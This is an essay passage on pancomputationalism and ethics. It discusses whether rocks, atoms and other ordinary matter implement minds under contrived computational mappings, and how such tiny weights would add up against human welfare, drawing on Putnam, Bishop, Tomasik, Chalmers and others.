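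He can also reject any weight that seems wrong on reflection, since the weights only express how much we care. This lets him avoid the worst results of 2^−*K*, but the technician then can't use the formula to work out how much to care about a patient whose memory is encrypted or full of pointers. The technician has to decide that first and then choose weights to match.

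## Adding up the welfare of weakly implemented minds in ordinary matter

If contrived mappings get small weights rather than zero, the hospital floor contains the dental patient's toothache to some tiny degree. The technician can safely ignore one floor tile, but there is so much ordinary matter in the world that these tiny weights could add up to a large total. Whether floors, rocks and stars could together matter more than all the patients depends on which computations they implement, how we add up the weights, and how many separate systems we count.

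### Everything computes something, or everything computes everything

Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system computes. In its weak form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "limited", each system implements one or a few computations. In its strong or "unlimited" form, each system implements every computation, or at least a vast number of unrelated ones. According to The Brains Blog's *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, almost everyone who writes about the philosophy of computation rejects the strong form, but many of their accounts imply the weak one.

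The strong form is older than Putnam's proof. The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss imagined a pail of water with so much molecular activity that the molecules might by chance briefly go through the steps of a human being's program. If running that program is enough for a mind, the pail would have a mind during that time.

A toothache presumably requires a complex program, so there are toothaches in rocks only if something like the strong form is true. Under the weak form, a rock implements only simple computations, which matter only if very simple computations can be slightly good or bad. So even if there are no toothaches in rocks, something in them might still matter. Tomasik's formula makes the distinction between the two forms less sharp, because under it every system implements every computation to some degree, though usually one very close to zero.

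### Dancing with pixies

Bishop (2009), in *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?*, uses minds in ordinary matter to argue against computationalism. He returns to the robot that looks at a red square. As long as the robot's input is fixed, its states form a single list without branches.

Bishop illustrates this with a machine that Alan Turing described, a wheel that clicks through three positions unless someone applies a brake. If the brake is on for two clicks and off for the next three, the machine goes through states 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 1. A wheel with six positions and no brake can match this sequence if we map its first three positions and its last one to state 1, its fourth to state 2 and its fifth to state 3. By Putnam's construction, any open system that never repeats a state can match the sequence too.

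The robot's list is much longer, but the same method works, so if the robot sees red because of its program, then a large enough wheel and every rock also see red. Bishop calls this argument "Dancing with Pixies" because the world would then be full of tiny dancing consciousnesses. He finds that implausible given what science tells us about the physical world.

The argument requires less than strong pancomputationalism. It requires only that every system can match every individual run of a computation, and that matching a run is enough to produce whatever experience that run produces. Most computationalists deny the second claim, usually because they think experience also depends on rows of the transition table that the run doesn't use.

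Douglas Hofstadter objected to such mappings because we can construct them only after the program has run. Bishop replies that we could run the robot twice with identical input. The second time, we know all its states in advance, and it presumably sees red just as it did before. This answers the objection well for the wheel, whose positions we can also predict, but less well for the rock, because we don't know in advance which states it will go through.

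Bishop also tries to show that the unused rows can't matter. A special compiler could delete the instructions that never run on a given input but keep the tests that might have led to them. The robot would then execute the same instructions as before, so by Maudlin's principle about identical activity it should still see red. Even if that is right, the trimmed program's stored values still act on one another during the run, and the wheel has no parts that correspond to them. One can therefore accept that the trimmed robot sees red and deny that the wheel does.

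### Protons that withdraw

In Reducing Suffering's *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*, Tomasik instead takes Putnam's proof to show that even simple physical systems have some morally relevant mental life. He thinks the moral total might come mostly from simple computations, which need no contrived mapping, rather than from human-like minds in walls. Elsewhere on Reducing Suffering, he writes that a wall carries out higher mental operations only under extremely weak interpretations, so it basically doesn't feel like anything to be a wall.

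For example, a hot stove triggers a reflex that pulls a hand away, and two protons repel each other when they are close together. Described abstractly enough, both follow the rule "if this condition holds, withdraw". The mechanism behind the reflex is vastly more complex, but Tomasik doesn't see where a process would become too simple to matter at all. Similarly, he notes on Reducing Suffering that a falling ball fits a crude definition of reinforcement, because it keeps doing what it was doing, only faster. These interpretations get high weights because they are simple, but the computations they describe have tiny moral value.

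Systems that each matter very little could together dominate total welfare if there are enough of them. The observable universe contains about 10^80 hydrogen atoms, and the Earth has about 10^10 people. If an atom matters 10^−70 times as much as a person, the atoms together matter as much as all of humanity.

### Adding the weights of all mappings

To work out the total for complex minds, we add the weights of all the mappings for a system. Suppose every string of bits counts as a mapping, and a mapping of *K* bits has a weight of 2^−*K*. There are two one-bit mappings with a weight of 1/2 each, four two-bit mappings with a weight of 1/4 each, and so on, so the mappings of each length have a total weight of 1. Mappings of up to a million bits therefore have a total weight of a million. The sum grows without limit as we include longer mappings, so a single pebble would have infinite weight.

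The usual remedy is to allow only self-delimiting descriptions, meaning that no description is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to one. Kraft's inequality, a theorem of information theory, guarantees that the total never exceeds one. If a fair coin is flipped forever and the results are written as 0s and 1s, the chance that the sequence begins with a particular *K*-bit description is 2^−*K*, which is its weight. The sequence can't begin with two of the descriptions, because the shorter one would then be the beginning of the longer one, so the chances can't add up to more than one.

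But this does not limit the welfare that the weights multiply. A mapping could assign to a rock a computation that contains 10^100 dental patients in pain. Since 10^100 is easy to describe, this mapping might need only 30 bits more than a mapping to one patient. The extra bits divide the weight by about 10^9, but there is 10^100 times as much pain. Other short descriptions specify far larger numbers, so the total again has no limit.

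We could prevent this by dividing each weight by the number of operations that the mapping requires, since writing out the states of 10^100 patients takes about 10^100 times as many operations as writing out the state of one. However, reading the states of a thousand patients who are actually being simulated also takes a thousand times as many operations as reading the state of one. Their thousand toothaches would therefore count as only one, unless we treated each patient's computer as a separate system instead of treating the whole hospital as a single system.

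### How much mind is in a kilogram of rock?

Suppose each atom counts as a separate system and changes steadily enough to serve as a clock. A contrived mapping that contains a mind's program can then match the atom to that mind. If the program is 100 bits long, the weight is 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. A kilogram of rock has some 10^25 atoms, so it contains about 8 × 10^−6 of such a mind, and roughly 130 tonnes of rock contain a whole one.

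The next table shows how many whole minds different amounts of matter add up to. The figures are based on assumed totals of 6 × 10^49 atoms in the Earth and 10^80 in the observable universe.

| Length of the mind's program | One kilogram of rock | The Earth | The observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 8 × 10^−6 | 5 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^49 |
| 200 bits | 6 × 10^−36 | 4 × 10^−11 | 6 × 10^19 |
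| 300 bits | 5 × 10^−66 | 3 × 10^−41 | 5 × 10^−11 |
| 1,000 bits | 9 × 10^−277 | 6 × 10^−252 | 9 × 10^−222 |

Program length affects the total much more than the amount of matter does. Ten times as much matter makes up for only about 3.3 extra bits, and the whole observable universe doesn't contain enough matter for even one mind whose program is longer than about 266 bits. By this count, the human-like minds in rocks add up to practically nothing, while minds with very short programs could far outnumber us. But the choice of programming language can change this. A language that described a 300-bit mind in 100 bits would move that mind to the top row.

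On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik reaches a similar view of his own mind by intuition. He suspects that the weight of a contrived mapping from a wall to his brain is about as small as the chance that randomly moving particles will form such a brain in a given period. Physicists call a brain that forms this way a Boltzmann brain.

The total also depends on how long matter and energy last. In an essay about fundamental physics on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik generously assumes that intelligent beings could keep computing for 10^200 years. But empty space might go on fluctuating for 10^(10^(10^56)) years before a new big bang. If these fluctuations count at all, they can outweigh any penalty in the table. He also cites a 2014 proposal by the physicist Sean Carroll and colleagues that such fluctuations don't really happen in quiet, empty space. Whether nearly all the value in the universe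 is in its empty future would then depend on an unsettled question in physics.

### Ten particles, 1,023 systems

Counting each atom once was a choice. Tomasik's original weights add up to one for each system, so the total weight equals the number of systems, which depends on how we divide up matter. Ten particles could be one system or ten. If every combination of them counts as a system, there are 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 systems, and an eleventh particle raises this to 2,047. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, points out that the 10^80 atoms of the observable universe would form about 2^(10^80) systems.

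This changes the results in the table. A speck of dust with 1,000 atoms has about 2^1000 combinations, which just offsets a weight of 2^−1000. If every combination can serve as a clock, the speck contains one whole mind with a 1,000-bit program. A tenth of a gram of rock would be enough for a mind with a program of 10^21 bits, the length in Almond's example.

Tomasik considers several narrower rules. One counts only connected systems, since it seems odd to count half of his brain together with half of the brain of someone on the other side of the planet. Under this rule, ten particles in a row form 55 systems. But a person's body plus a little of the air in front of it is also connected, so one toothache would still occur in an astronomical number of overlapping systems. Another rule counts only the smallest system that fits a template for each kind of experience. This excludes the air, but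 it might leave out experiences that matter if our list of templates is too short.

We also can't count only the largest minds or only the smallest. In one thought experiment, the people of China simulate a brain by telephone. If this produces a mind, it is distinct from theirs, and they remain conscious as parts of it. Tomasik hasn't found a rule for what to count that satisfies him. For now, he counts the systems that stand out most at each level of organisation.

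A length penalty could help here too. If a mapping must also specify which atoms belong to the system, picking one of the 2^1000 combinations of 1,000 atoms takes about 1,000 bits. All the combinations together then have about as much weight as one system had before, and the speck of dust no longer contains a whole mind. If every description must start from the whole universe, the weights of everything in it add up to at most one. But this doesn't settle whether rocks matter more than people. Picking out one atom among 10^80 takes about 266 bits, but finding a patient also takes many bits, so the penalty reduces the weight of both, and there are still far more atoms.

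Counting computations isn't easy even with natural mappings. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an objection to the weak form based on computer models. We can model a brain or a galaxy with larger or smaller grid cells and longer or shorter time steps. If every accurate model gives another computation that the system performs, we have no obvious way to count them.

### Setting a minimum

Ignoring all weights below some minimum, such as 10^−20, would keep rocks out of the calculation and reduce every entry in the table to zero. But it would also exclude a simulated patient whose weight has fallen to 10^−77 because someone destroyed the 256-bit key to the patient's encrypted memory. Almond's objection to cut-offs applies here too.

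We could instead require a minimum of complexity. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, notes that suffering in animals depends on specific genes and neural structures, and infers that simple systems without even remote analogues of these structures are unlikely to suffer. He compares suffering to the wish to go to a Taylor Swift concert and share it with one's Instagram followers, which we have no reason to attribute to an electron. This seems a good reply to the proton example. The protons' repulsion resembles the withdrawal of a hand, but a reflex can pull a hand away without any pain, so the protons may still lack whatever makes a burn hurt.

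Vinding's argument doesn't apply to complex minds under contrived mappings, because the mapping can supply an analogue of every structure in a brain. It also makes suffering in atoms unlikely but not impossible. If there is a one in a billion chance that an atom matters 10^−50 times as much as a person, then 10^80 atoms have the same expected value as 10^21 people.

Chalmers holds that the threat of panpsychism has disappeared, because no physically possible system implements a complex automaton trivially. On this view, the toothache in a rock has a weight of exactly zero, however many rocks or combinations of atoms we count. But the view implies that experience can depend on behaviour that nothing triggers, and it still needs the further condition that would exclude the prime-testing scale. Being only 99.9% sure that Chalmers is right also helps very little, because the remaining chance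 of one in 1,000 reduces the expected total only about as much as adding ten bits to every program.

Chalmers's answer also does not rule out simple computations. As Reducing Suffering notes, he has suggested that even thermostats may have experiences, in which case experience is probably everywhere. On Piccinini's mechanistic account, rocks and atoms would not compute at all, but whether a system feels pain might then depend on its history.

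### Do the pains and pleasures cancel?

If a rock's states can be mapped onto those of a patient in pain, they can also be mapped onto those of someone enjoying a cup of tea. If contrived mappings like these supply as much pleasure as pain, perhaps we can ignore both when adding up welfare.

Pains and pleasures would have to cancel almost perfectly for the total to be negligible. According to the table, 100-bit minds in the Earth's atoms add up to 5 × 10^19 whole minds. If there are that many minds in pain, and the pleasures fall short by one part in a billion, the difference is 5 × 10^10 minds in pain, more than the number of people alive. The weights give no reason to expect such a close match. If the shortest program for a pain is one bit shorter than the shortest program for an equally strong pleasure, there is about twice as much pain as pleasure.

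Another version of the argument appeals to our ignorance. A commenter called Arepo, whom Tomasik quotes on Reducing Suffering, wrote that if plants or grains of sand feel pain, we can't predict how or why, and that without information we should assume equal expected value. Tomasik replies that even a little more thought might reveal an imbalance. There is also already an imbalance for anyone who thinks suffering matters more than happiness. If suffering counts twice as much, an equal amount of pleasure offsets only half the badness of the pain.

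Cancellation is also plausible only where we can choose the mapping freely. On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik discusses a video-game character that runs away when someone shoots at it. Saying that it dislikes bullets is much more natural than saying that it loves them and runs away to savour each one. If simple processes matter under their most natural interpretation, we can't remove their suffering by choosing a less natural one.

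### If nothing we do changes the total

Perhaps we can ignore the minds in rocks because our choices don't affect them. If the technician grinds a floor tile to dust, its atoms keep changing steadily, and the same contrived mappings still fit them.

Tomasik supports this with a bet, described on Reducing Suffering. Three computers run identical copies of a program, one in a blue room and two in a red room. Each copy has to bet on the colour of its room without seeing it. They all make the same choice, so if they bet on red, two of the three win. With a contrived mapping, we can also find copies in the wall. But the wall's molecules stop matching the program at the next step unless we add more rules to the mapping, and we can always add rules that make those copies win, whichever colour they bet on. So only the copies on the computers give the program a reason to prefer one bet over the other.

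This is convincing for contrived mappings if we count each atom once, but it fails if we count connected systems. Ten particles in a row form 55 connected systems, but breaking the row in half leaves only 30, 15 in each half. The technician would then destroy most of the weight in the tile by grinding it to dust.

Our choices could also affect simple processes. Heating matter, for example, makes its atoms move faster and collide more often. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik speculates that a very advanced civilisation might change how stars turn light elements into heavy ones, or even trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of space into a lower-energy state. He also considers the possibility that sentience in physics is tied to energy, in which case we couldn't change the total, because energy is conserved. Without such a law, the no-difference argument depends on our having almost no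 influence. If the total is 5 × 10^19 minds, changing it by one part in 10^15 affects the equivalent of 50,000 minds.

### Tiny weights and huge numbers

We could also refuse to let a huge number of tiny amounts of welfare outweigh one person's. Many ethicists already do this with small harms. Kowalczyk explains in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (2024) that they would save one person's life rather than any number of people from losing a finger, though they would let one person die to save enough people from losing an arm. On this view, called limited aggregation, we add up smaller harms against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in size.

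Limited aggregation would let the technician ignore atoms, since whatever happens to one atom is far less bad than a toothache. Complex minds in rocks are harder to classify, because each has a whole toothache with a tiny weight. If the weight measures the quantity of pain, or how much we should care, each toothache is a tiny harm and the technician can ignore any number of them. If the weight is the probability that the toothache is real, each one is a substantial harm that probably doesn't exist, and the technician needs a rule for ignoring small probabilities to set it aside.

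A rule of ignoring very small probabilities can go badly wrong. If 10^30 people each have an independent one in 10^30 chance of getting a toothache, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will get it, and ignoring each person's risk would mean ignoring that 63%. Minds in rocks are different, because their existence depends on a single theory. If that theory is false, none of the atoms has a mind, however many there are. We could therefore restrict the rule to small probabilities that all depend on the same unlikely theory. But we would then have to ignore that theory no matter how much suffering it implied.

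Tomasik has another reason to distrust the multiplication, known as the two-envelopes problem. Suppose you think it equally likely that an atom matters 10^−60 times as much as a person and that it matters 10^−90 times as much. If you measure everything in people, an atom is worth about 5 × 10^−61 of a person on average, and 10^80 atoms outweigh 10^10 people by a factor of 5 × 10^9. If you measure everything in atoms, a person is worth about 5 × 10^89 atoms on average, and the people outweigh the atoms by a factor of 5 × 10^19. Tomasik thinks these weights are moral attitudes and not facts, so for him nothing makes either unit the right one. Someone who believes there is a fact about how much pain an atom feels could reasonably use a human toothache as the unit under both views, and the atoms would then outweigh the people.

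He also warns on Reducing Suffering that we could construct countless arguments in which some unlikely idea seems to outweigh everything else. In practice, he suggests dividing resources. About 10% might go to higher animals, 25% to insects and similar creatures, 40% to digital minds in the far future, and 25% to the most speculative possibilities, including suffering in physics. This keeps all the resources from going to atoms, but only because he chooses the shares without multiplying each thing's weight by how many there are. Physics would get no more than its part of the 25% even if the universe had a billion times as many atoms.
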